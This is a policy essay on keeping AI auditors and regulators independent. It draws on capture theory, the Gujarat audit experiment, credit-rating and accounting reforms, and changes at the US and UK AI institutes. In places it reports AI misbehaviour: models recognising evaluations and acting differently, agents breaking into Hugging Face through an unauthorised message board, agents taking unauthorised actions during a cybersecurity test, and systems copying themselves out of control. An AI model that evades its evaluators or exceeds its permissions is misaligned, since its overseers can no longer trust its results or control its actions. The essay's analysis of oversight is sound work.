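The best rule depends on which mistake is worse. Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation and Development*, uses work by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz to compare two ways of using a pair of honest but fallible reviewers. Let *s* be the share of models that are safe, *a* the chance that a reviewer accepts an unsafe model, and *r* the chance that a reviewer rejects a safe one. A safe model brings a benefit *B* and an unsafe one does damage *D*. Requiring both reviewers to approve is better than letting either one approve if

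(1 − *s*) × *a*(1 − *a*) × *D* > *s* × *r*(1 − *r*) × *B*.

If 80% of models are safe, and reviewers wrongly reject 10% of safe models and wrongly approve 10% of unsafe ones, the stricter rule is better when the damage from an unsafe model is more than four times the benefit of a safe one. If reviewers wrongly reject 30% of safe models, the damage has to be more than nine times the benefit. The stricter rule therefore makes sense for a model that might escape its operators' control, but perhaps not for a routine update to a chatbot.

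### Why supervisors side with the people they supervise

The economic theory of capture explains where a figure like 20% might come from. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985) studies organisations with three levels. Someone at the top wants a job done, someone at the bottom does it, and a supervisor between them knows more about the work than the person at the top.

In one of Tirole's examples, a factory worker makes parts and an engineer checks a sample for faults. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived. An engineer who earns a fixed salary and has no private dealings with the worker has no reason to lie, so the owner can cut the worker's pay when the engineer finds faults. But if the two can make secret deals, the worker can offer the engineer a share of the pay that a false report would save. In this extreme case, the owner learns nothing from the engineer's reports and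 might as well not employ an engineer. Supervision becomes useful again if the owner later gets some evidence of quality and can link the engineer's pay to it. For an AI auditor, that evidence might be an accident or a second test, but a rare catastrophe would come too late.

Tirole expected most secret rewards to be favours rather than money. The sociologist Michel Crozier had found that foremen at a French accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their employees. Long relationships make such alliances easier, because each side can return a favour later. Tirole suggested that this is one reason organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. AI audits that last several years or place evaluators inside a company face the same problem. The evaluators learn more over time, but they also have more opportunities to trade favours, so rotating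 them would help.

Secrecy makes capture easier too. According to *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), an interest group has more power when it wants regulation that leaves legislators knowing much less than the industry.

### Splitting the work between regulators

Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) showed that dividing regulatory tasks can protect against capture even if none of the regulators is public-spirited. An example much cruder than their model shows why.

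Suppose hiding a failed test is worth 100 to a developer. If only one auditor has the evidence, the developer can offer up to 100 for silence, so the government would have to offer more than 100 for an honest report. If two auditors each have enough evidence to expose the failure, the developer must bribe both. The government can then offer 51 to whichever auditor reports first. The developer would have to pay each auditor at least 51, or 102 in total, which is more than hiding the failed test is worth.

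This works only if the auditors act separately. If they bargain as a pair, they compare a single reward of 51 with a joint bribe of up to 100, and the developer can buy their silence again. Laffont considers this the major weakness of the theory, since perfect collusion between regulators would bring back all the problems of having only one. A government can make collusion harder by giving regulators different information, so that neither knows exactly what the other could reveal.

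Laffont also warns against bodies that supervise each other, because they can easily trade leniency. An AI standards body run by a few developers has this problem. A scheme in which a few leading AI states inspected one another's regulators would have it too, unless the states were rivals with strong reasons to expose each other.

A government can also separate the people who inspect a company before an accident from those who investigate afterwards. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, found that this helps prevent capture even if the company could corrupt both. Large bribes are disproportionately hard to hide, so a company prefers to spread its payments over a long relationship with one official. Splitting the job leaves fewer chances to do this. The inspector also has to worry that the investigator will discover the deal.

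Canada's transport department once set aviation standards, licensed airlines and investigated crashes. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board to investigate accidents. The US Department of Energy instead combined two offices that oversaw nuclear safety, and Hiriart and colleagues doubt that this was wise. By the same reasoning, an agency that approves an AI model should not lead the investigation if the model later escapes. But if the president can dismiss the heads of both agencies, separating them protects much less against capture by the White House than against capture by a developer.

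Splitting regulation among several agencies might also help a government keep its promises. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, explains the use of several regulators as a response to governments' limited ability to commit themselves. In that model, a second regulator reduces what a company gains from its private information but also makes the overall outcome less efficient.

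### When extra safeguards fail together

Overseers can fail together even if nobody captures them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons:

- One fault can defeat every safeguard. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a DC-10 aircraft with several hydraulic lines, all of which ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed.
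- People take less care when they expect others to catch mistakes. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it crashed in 2004, apparently because of switches that someone had installed upside down.
- People take more risks when they feel protected, as when drivers with seat belts go faster.

All three could happen with AI. Several auditors might use the same test, which a model has learned to recognise. A regulator might skim a report because two other bodies have already approved it. A developer might train a more dangerous model because it trusts the auditors to find any problems. Norman adds that conscientious workers get around safeguards that stop them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open locked doors. Engineers who need six approvals for every small change might get around the approval process too.

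The size of these effects is uncertain, and Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much it depends on the assumptions. Suppose one guard alone has a 75% chance of stopping an attack. In Sagan's example, each extra guard lowers each guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn considers it more plausible that each extra guard lowers that chance by a fixed proportion of its current value.

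| Number of guards | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each extra guard takes off 15% of the current value | Each extra guard takes off 5% of the current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless under the first assumption and almost perfect under the last. Bunn also points out that a larger force can require two people to be present for dangerous tasks, and that one traitor among 20 guards does less harm than one among five. Sagan's argument is therefore a reason to study how overseers affect one another, but it doesn't show that a second or third auditor would do harm.

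In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a facility hiring more guards. Security improved at first, then declined because the facility's ability to vet and supervise guards did not grow with their number, making it easier for an enemy to infiltrate. Shirking made the decline worse, but overconfidence alone did not cause one. AI oversight could improve and then decline in the same way if governments licensed many auditors without giving the accreditor more staff to check them.

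### What AI overseers share

Most frontier developers are based in the US or China. The home government can pressure the developer, its auditors, its regulator and often its cloud provider at the same time. Oversight bodies with different names and budgets can therefore all depend on the same few officials.

The layers also share sources of information. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) stated that claims about AI safety still relied entirely on evaluations by the companies or by outside assessors they had selected. This is an overstatement, since government institutes had also tested some models. But if a regulator, an insurer and a court all rely on the same company-selected assessor, they have only one source of evidence between them.

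Evaluators who have worked for the same developers may share blind spots, and many depend on the same funders because there is too little money from outside the industry. Some evaluators may also use AI to read test results. If they all use the same developer's model, a flaw in it could affect every audit, including audits of that developer.

The models themselves can cause several layers of oversight to fail together. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. If a model recognised every auditor's tests, adding more honest auditors would help little.

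Rost defines a resilient institution partly by its variety and lack of a single point of failure. American courts' use of algorithms to predict reoffending does fairly well by this standard. States choose among several tools, and judges can restrict them, so one failure can't compromise the whole country. But nobody monitors the tools nationally, and states don't share data on how well the tools work. AI overseers that avoided all contact with one another could have the same problem, because each might see only part of a dangerous pattern.

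Some evidence about AI can come from sources other than developers. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts and proposed an international monitoring body that would use public information to look for AI systems outside human control. For example, it could collect conversations in which users report deceptive behaviour, or look for signs that a system is copying itself to new computers. An observatory run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has already used the first method to document hundreds of incidents.

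Such a monitor would be hard for a developer to silence, but it would see less. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that much of the most useful evidence is private and that public information can't reliably reveal a loss of control as it happens. The monitor would be especially weak in the test case, because a government could run the model on its own secure computers. Bollinger and colleagues think the most valuable step governments and donors could take is to provide long-term funding from outside the industry.

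### How two government institutes changed

The US AI Safety Institute shows how a government can change an overseer without abolishing it. The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced plans to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

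Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that the new centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would also examine foreign influence through adversaries' AI. NIST (2025) described the centre as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. Lutnick's examples of risks did not include loss of control, although his list was not exhaustive.

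People disagree about how much the institute's mission changed. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) argues that it moved completely from safety to deregulation. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) presents the change as a continuation of the core mission under a new name. MacKenzie's view fits the first months better, because the centre kept testing models for serious dangers.

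Later developments are more worrying. By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It was still officially an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials had recently started giving informal reports to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). The centre and the White House now look much less like separate layers. None of this proves that the White House changed a test result, but outsiders can no longer read the research to check.

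In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A law could make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not prevent informal pressure unless it also protected the centre's leadership and its right to publish.

The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. Wallsten considers this similar to what happened to the American institute. That seems too harsh, because the British institute kept its technical staff and continued to test frontier models. But both institutes now give less attention to social harms, so neither can make up for the other's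 neglect.

The two institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. They kept cooperating after their mandates changed, and in September 2025 OpenAI described working with both to find weaknesses in its systems. The new mandates therefore narrowed joint testing towards security but didn't end it. The American centre's silence about its results could do more damage, because outsiders who see only British results can't tell whether the two teams agreed.

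Wallsten argues that the international network of institutes is only as durable as its most fragile member. This is true of a joint test whose results need every member's approval before publication. If each institute can publish on its own, the others can continue when one drops out.

### Which single actor could disable each design?

In the test case, the developer and its home government want the same thing, so any system that relies on one to restrain the other will fail. The table shows who could make each of the four main designs ineffective for that model.

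| Design | Who could disable it | How | What might still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying states | The home government | Put the model under military control, outside the agreement | Foreign regulators' control over products sold in their markets |
| Treaty inspectorate | The US or China | Run the model at a secret site, veto penalties or withdraw | The rival's own intelligence and its threat to stop holding back |
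| Auditors licensed by the US government | The president | Put pressure on both the licensing agency and the regulator | State laws, courts and European regulators |
| Industry body | The developer, or the government as a major customer | Resign, or offer contracts to the body's members | Bad publicity and competitors' complaints |

The treaty inspectorate has an advantage in resisting capture, even though either the US or China could stop it from imposing penalties. The two countries have opposing interests, so an American president can't easily persuade Chinese inspectors to keep quiet about an American model. Two American agencies offer less protection, even with separate budgets and offices. But a rival might also object to a safe model just to slow its competitor down. If both countries had to approve every model, each could block the other's.

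Shared electronic locks on chips could reduce this problem. If approving a model required any three of five governments, and a captor had an independent 20% chance of controlling each one, the chance of a wrong approval would be 5.8%. But if three of the five always followed the same ally, the captor would need to control only that ally, and the chance would rise to 20%, the same as with a single key-holder.

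### How to tell whether layers are independent

A useful first step would be to list who appoints, pays and employs each overseer, and who supplies its information, computers and tests. An organisation that appears in every layer could cause them all to fail. Publishing the list would let outsiders look for connections that officials missed, though it would not reveal secret promises or friendships.

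Shared mistakes are better evidence that auditors aren't independent than agreement is, since honest auditors should agree about an obviously dangerous model. Suppose researchers hide 200 known flaws in a set of test systems, and two auditors each miss 40. If their mistakes are independent, there should be about eight flaws that both miss (200 × 0.2 × 0.2). If both miss the same 30, they probably share a blind spot, and the second audit adds much less than it seems to.

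Bunn recommends a similar approach for nuclear security, in which mock attackers test the guards. The people who design these exercises should be independent of the guards, who may not want to discover that they have been relying on one another. But guards know when an exercise is taking place and may be more careful than usual, so AI auditors should sometimes receive planted flaws without warning.

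No exercise can fully imitate pressure from a president or a company with billions of dollars at stake, so evidence about how overseers respond to such pressure has to come from real disputes. If a government replaced the head of one oversight body, researchers could check whether the others kept publishing unwelcome results about the same developers. The best evidence would be a case in which an overseer exposed a failure that its own government wanted to hide, and kept its staff, budget and access afterwards.

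## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The developer that chooses and pays an auditor can put pressure on it, as a president can. Kalkar and colleagues observe that outside evaluation of AI usually happens because a developer has volunteered for it or commissioned it. The White House accord lets developers hire any auditor they like.

Supporters of an audit market expect reputation and competition to keep auditors honest. An auditor's approval is valuable only if insurers, customers and courts trust it, so a firm that sells false approvals risks losing all its clients. Critics reply that the client chooses the auditor, and many clients prefer a favorable result to an accurate one. An auditor can then profit from being known among clients as lenient, as long as the public doesn't find out.

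### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied these audits with the state's pollution regulator in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, highly polluting plants had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their measurements to the regulator.

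Under the old system, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Despite these safeguards, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

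The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
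- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles. They placed 73% of them between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but high enough to be believable. Repeat measurements found that 59% of the plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as meeting the standard.

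The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting better firms. Some cheating continued under the new system, where auditors reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. The size of the fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

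Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings that met the standard hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits changed behaviour mainly at plants that could expect a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

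The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineering colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Gujarat was convinced enough that in 2015 it began using software to assign auditors at random across the state.

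### What carries over to AI

AI auditors have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's factory auditors, and outsiders would find it just as hard to notice a skipped test. A second team could repeat part of an AI audit too. This would be easier in one respect, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model, whereas a factory's pollution changes from day to day.

Repeating a test on an AI model, however, is less informative than taking a second pollution reading from a chimney. The repeat would catch an auditor that lied or was careless, but it would reveal little if the model recognised the test both times.

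The AI market is also much smaller. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while frontier AI has a handful of developers and few teams able to test their models. A developer could often guess who its next auditor would be and start building a relationship with them. AI auditors may also need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they have a lot to learn about the client.

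Better auditors don't help with companies that refuse an audit. About 30% of the plants in each group filed no report in a typical year, and the new system made no clear difference. Gujarat's regulator had also cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. AI regulators have much less of a record of tough action, so accurate audits might change developers' behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

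Related work by the same economists found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But this incentive was too weak to stop widespread false reporting, and supporters of AI audit markets need to explain why it would be stronger when AI developers are the clients.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. American agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

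By the 2000s, banks were paying agencies to rate securities built from risky mortgages. As Kalkar and colleagues explain, a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

The agencies also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so the payment system wasn't the only cause. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to commercial pressure. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged securities more accurately than the team closer to its business side. In the other, the ratings of an agency paid by issuers differed more from those of an agency paid by investors when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

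A few well-known agencies dominated the market, but the need to protect their valuable reputations didn't stop them, perhaps because the fee for the next deal arrived immediately and any damage came years later. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign an agency to each new security of this kind. The final law instead asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it.

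### Company accounts after Enron

In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. A strict audit would have put both fees at risk. The market did punish Andersen, which collapsed in 2002 after the fraud came to light, but by then investors had lost their money.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made the partner in charge of each audit step aside after five years. The company still pays the auditor, though its independent audit committee does the hiring, so the American experience provides little evidence about assigned auditors. It is more useful for judging whether inspection works, because the Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors.

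Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* found that inspection reports from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could be used to distinguish good auditors from bad ones, but found no evidence that the earlier peer reviews could. Plans in which AI developers certify auditors or check each other's work could have the same weakness.

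Inspection also seems to improve audits. Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries, so researchers could compare auditors it could inspect with those it couldn't. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* found better audits where inspectors had access. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) found that auditors became more willing to criticise companies' financial controls when inspectors reported more deficiencies in audits of those controls.

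*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections of auditors began, which suggests that investors found the accounts more believable. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* linked inspections abroad to the auditors' clients raising extra capital worth 1.4% of their assets, with larger effects where no local regulator inspected auditors. An honest AI developer might likewise find it easier to get insurance or customers if someone inspected its auditor.

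Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* describes research by Daniel Aobdia using data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Firms spent more time on a client and did better work after inspectors criticised the audit, but spent less time and did worse work after an audit passed. An inspector of AI auditors should therefore avoid suggesting that a firm that has just passed is safe from another check.

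These studies are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because most rely on indirect signs of audit quality, such as how much a company's profits depend on its managers' estimates. Nobody can measure the true state of a company's accounts directly, the way an engineer can measure smoke.

### Boeing's employees as inspectors

An auditor depends on its client even more if the client employs it. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, but in 2009 Boeing joined a system under which it selected and managed its own.

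Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A committee of the House of Representatives found that some Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about safety problems and hadn't told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure.

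FAA staff might not have prevented the crashes either, since the same committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. But the case is a reason to ask who manages the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to place inside their companies. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements about publishing these evaluators' findings have already begun. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve Boeing's representatives individually and introduced penalties for interfering with their work. Similar rules could protect an evaluator who works inside an AI company.

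### A common fund that assigns auditors

In Kalkar and colleagues' plan for a common fund, a separate administrator within the body that approves IVOs would collect compulsory fees and assign the auditors. An audit would go through five steps:

1. The developer pays in advance. Its fee depends on the expected work, including how many families of models it has and how much they change.
2. Approved IVOs bid for the audit by submitting a plan of what they would test and how.
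3. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects technically weak bids before it compares prices. If several good bids remain, it rotates the work or holds a competition under published rules.
4. The developer can object if the chosen IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a necessary skill, but it can't pick a replacement.
5. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages. The IVO earns the same whether the model passes or fails, and the administrator doesn't see the findings.

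The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the developers nor the original auditor could veto.

Parts of this plan already exist elsewhere. American companies pay compulsory fees that fund the PCAOB, and drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their products. A voluntary fund would be less secure. Meta initially put $130 million, to cover six years, into a trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. The board still depends on Meta to add more money.

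Compulsory fees don't remove the industry's influence entirely. American drug companies negotiate the terms of their fees with the regulator every five years, and have used the negotiations to get review deadlines. AI developers might ask for deadlines too, and a tight deadline can weaken an audit even if no one chose a lenient auditor.

### Smaller changes

Governments could copy a remedy from British financial regulation without creating a permanent fund. When the Financial Conduct Authority is worried about a firm, it can demand a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the expert, and the firm always pays. This works only if the regulator already suspects a problem, so it suits an investigation after an incident better than routine testing. It also gives much less protection if the firm appoints the expert.

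Banning auditors from selling advice to the AI developers they audit would stop them from examining safeguards they had helped design. The evidence that such bans make auditors stricter is mixed. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found that auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less willing to warn that a client might go out of business. A ban also forces scarce experts to choose between helping developers and auditing them. A ban is still worth having for AI, because few outsiders could tell whether an auditor had been too lenient in judging its own work.

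Rotation limits the time an auditor and a client have to become friends or trade favours. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit before the experiment, and it didn't prevent false reports because plants still chose their next auditor. Rotation seems to work only if someone other than the client assigns the auditor. Replacing auditors also loses what they have learned about the client, which matters more for an AI audit that takes months to learn than for a one-day factory visit.

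Re-checking works best with assignment too, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an auditor would gain *G* by hiding a failed test. There is a chance *q* that someone re-checks the audit and a chance *d* that the re-check exposes the lie, which would cost the auditor future income *L*. Honesty pays if

*q* × *d* × *L* > *G*.

If pleasing the developer would bring repeat business worth $1 million, and the two chances are 20% and 80%, the auditor must have more than $6.25 million of future income at stake, which a small firm might not have. If assignment cuts the value of that repeat business to $200,000, the threshold falls to $1.25 million.

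### Are there enough good auditors?

The most serious objection to assigning auditors, rather than letting developers choose them, is that few people can audit a frontier model. A developer may know which team understands its systems best, and a lottery might result in a weaker one.

In 2012, the Italian government stopped letting mayors choose the auditors of town budgets and began drawing auditors at random from a list as each town's existing contract expired. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with those that switched later. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Towns increased their debt repayments by 9% and their budget surpluses by 8%, mainly by collecting more property tax.

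The reform also attracted almost 14,000 new auditors, who made up about 60% of the pool. In small towns, these newcomers produced most of the improvement. Results also improved in larger towns, where the law required previous experience as a town auditor. Opening the market therefore didn't ruin audit quality, and some capable people may have stayed out earlier because they lacked connections.

Vannutelli also found larger effects where the auditors were more expert. Italy had more than 150,000 registered accountants, and the new auditors had as much general accounting experience as those already doing the job. AI has no comparable pool of auditors. Cybersecurity testers and academic researchers could do some of the work, but they would need training and access to models.

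Results from South Korea are mixed. *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Choi and Kallapur, 2021) studied companies whose auditors the regulator sometimes chose, and found no improvement in audit quality in the years when it did. In 2019 the country introduced a system in which a company chooses its auditor for six years and the regulator chooses for the next three. *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (Kim and Kim) found that this system was associated with better financial reporting.

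Korean companies argue that the improvement came from replacing the auditor and that the regulator didn't need to choose the new one, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit*. They also complain about the cost. The newspaper's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years* reports that the average audit fee for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2022, although new rules on minimum audit hours contributed to the increase.

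An assigned auditor can be less skilled than the one a developer prefers and still pass fewer unsafe models, because it is less likely to be captured. Suppose, as in the earlier audit example, that the developer's preferred auditor misses 10% of unsafe models when honest and has a 30% chance of capture, so it passes 37% of them overall. An assigned auditor with a 5% chance of capture does better if it misses fewer than about 34% when honest. It would pass 29% overall if it missed 25% when honest, but 43% if it missed 40%, in which case the developer's choice would be safer.

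The shortage of competent audit teams is an argument against drawing at random from everyone who wants the work. The administrator could instead decide which teams are competent for a particular audit and draw one of those at random. It could appoint that team for two or three years, to give the team time to learn, and pay for a newer team to work alongside it. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of their fund for training and new entrants, which should ease the shortage over time.

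### When the government wants a good result

These remedies were mostly designed to protect auditors from their clients. They are less effective when the government also wants to use a model that has failed a loss-of-control test. Officials who control the common fund could steer the audit to a friendly IVO, and a regulator under the same government might never order a special review.

A random draw is harder for officials to influence than a selection committee. J-PAL notes that Gujarat's software leaves neither auditors nor regulators any discretion over who audits a particular plant. Kalkar and colleagues' committee could judge expertise better than software, but officials could put pressure on its members. The committee could instead list competent teams before anyone knew which model they would test, and a public lottery could then pick one. A minister would have to corrupt the whole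 list to be sure of the result.

The government can still overrule an auditor who was assigned at random. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of environmental auditors and ban them from auditing their own work. Under the same rules, if an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's report is final.

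## Whether an outside auditor can learn enough to be believed

Even an auditor that the developer neither chose nor paid depends on the developer for evidence, because the developer has the model, the training records and the staff who know what went wrong. An auditor that publishes harsh findings may get less access next time. One that works beside the developer's staff long enough to understand everything may become reluctant to criticise them.

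METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has been open about this pressure, which can arise without any threat from a company. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In a footnote, METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, although METR stands by its conclusions.

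### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What an auditor can learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether the released product gives dangerous answers to ordinary queries | Unreleased models, and abilities that safeguards hide |
| Raised limits (many more queries, or safeguards switched off) | How often rare failures happen, and what the model can do without safeguards | Why the model behaves as it does |
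| Fine-tuning (training the model further) | Whether a thief or determined user could bring out a hidden ability | Whether the model would use that ability unprompted |
| Model internals | Some evidence of what drives the model's answers | Anything that today's immature methods can't interpret |
| Internal records | Whether the company ran the tests it described and reported all the results | Events that nobody recorded, and records the company left out |
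| Interviews | Why managers made a decision, and which records to ask for | Whatever staff are afraid to say |

An auditor with only public access could not have examined the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

Raising an auditor's usage limits matters because serious failures can be rare. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who can run 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it. With 30,000 attempts, the chance is 95%.

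Records are hard to use without people to explain them. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argued that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. His comparison is exaggerated, but an engineer can quickly tell an auditor which documents matter.

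The Hugging Face investigation shows how an auditor's access limits what it can conclude. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, so it could describe how roughly 1,200 agents came to use an unauthorised message board and how about 700 of them joined the attack. It was much less able to explain why OpenAI's training had produced agents that behaved this way. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

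### How much time and access auditors get

Auditors often have to work quickly. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to check some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Kalkar and colleagues also cite reports of very short deadlines and of developers limiting what evaluators can learn about a model.

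OpenAI first planned to have METR's team on site for two days. After the team asked about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. To read all the transcripts in that time, three people would each have had to get through about 72 a day, and every one was extremely long. The team relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material and warned that these agents were often unreliable.

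OpenAI also set the dates that METR could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to ask OpenAI whether it had restricted the audit, citing a newspaper report that the company had allowed data from only one week. METR says the agreed period was 18 days, although nearly all the transcripts it read came from the last week.

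According to the senator's letter, other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently by OpenAI's agents. If a developer doesn't mention such a site, an auditor has no reason to ask for records about it.

Still, OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and widened the team's access on request. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. The access was good by industry standards, but OpenAI could have refused any of it.

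Government testers who don't depend on a developer's money may still need its permission to test its models. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests models before release under voluntary agreements. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given the institute versions of its models without the usual safeguards, along with prototypes of the safeguards. The institute responded with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

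The institute can also publish unwelcome results. A letter to OpenAI from the Office of Representative Casar cites the institute's August 2026 disclosure that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test, both involving real outside accounts or services. But British law does not require developers to submit models for these tests, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline.

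### The promise to let evaluators inside

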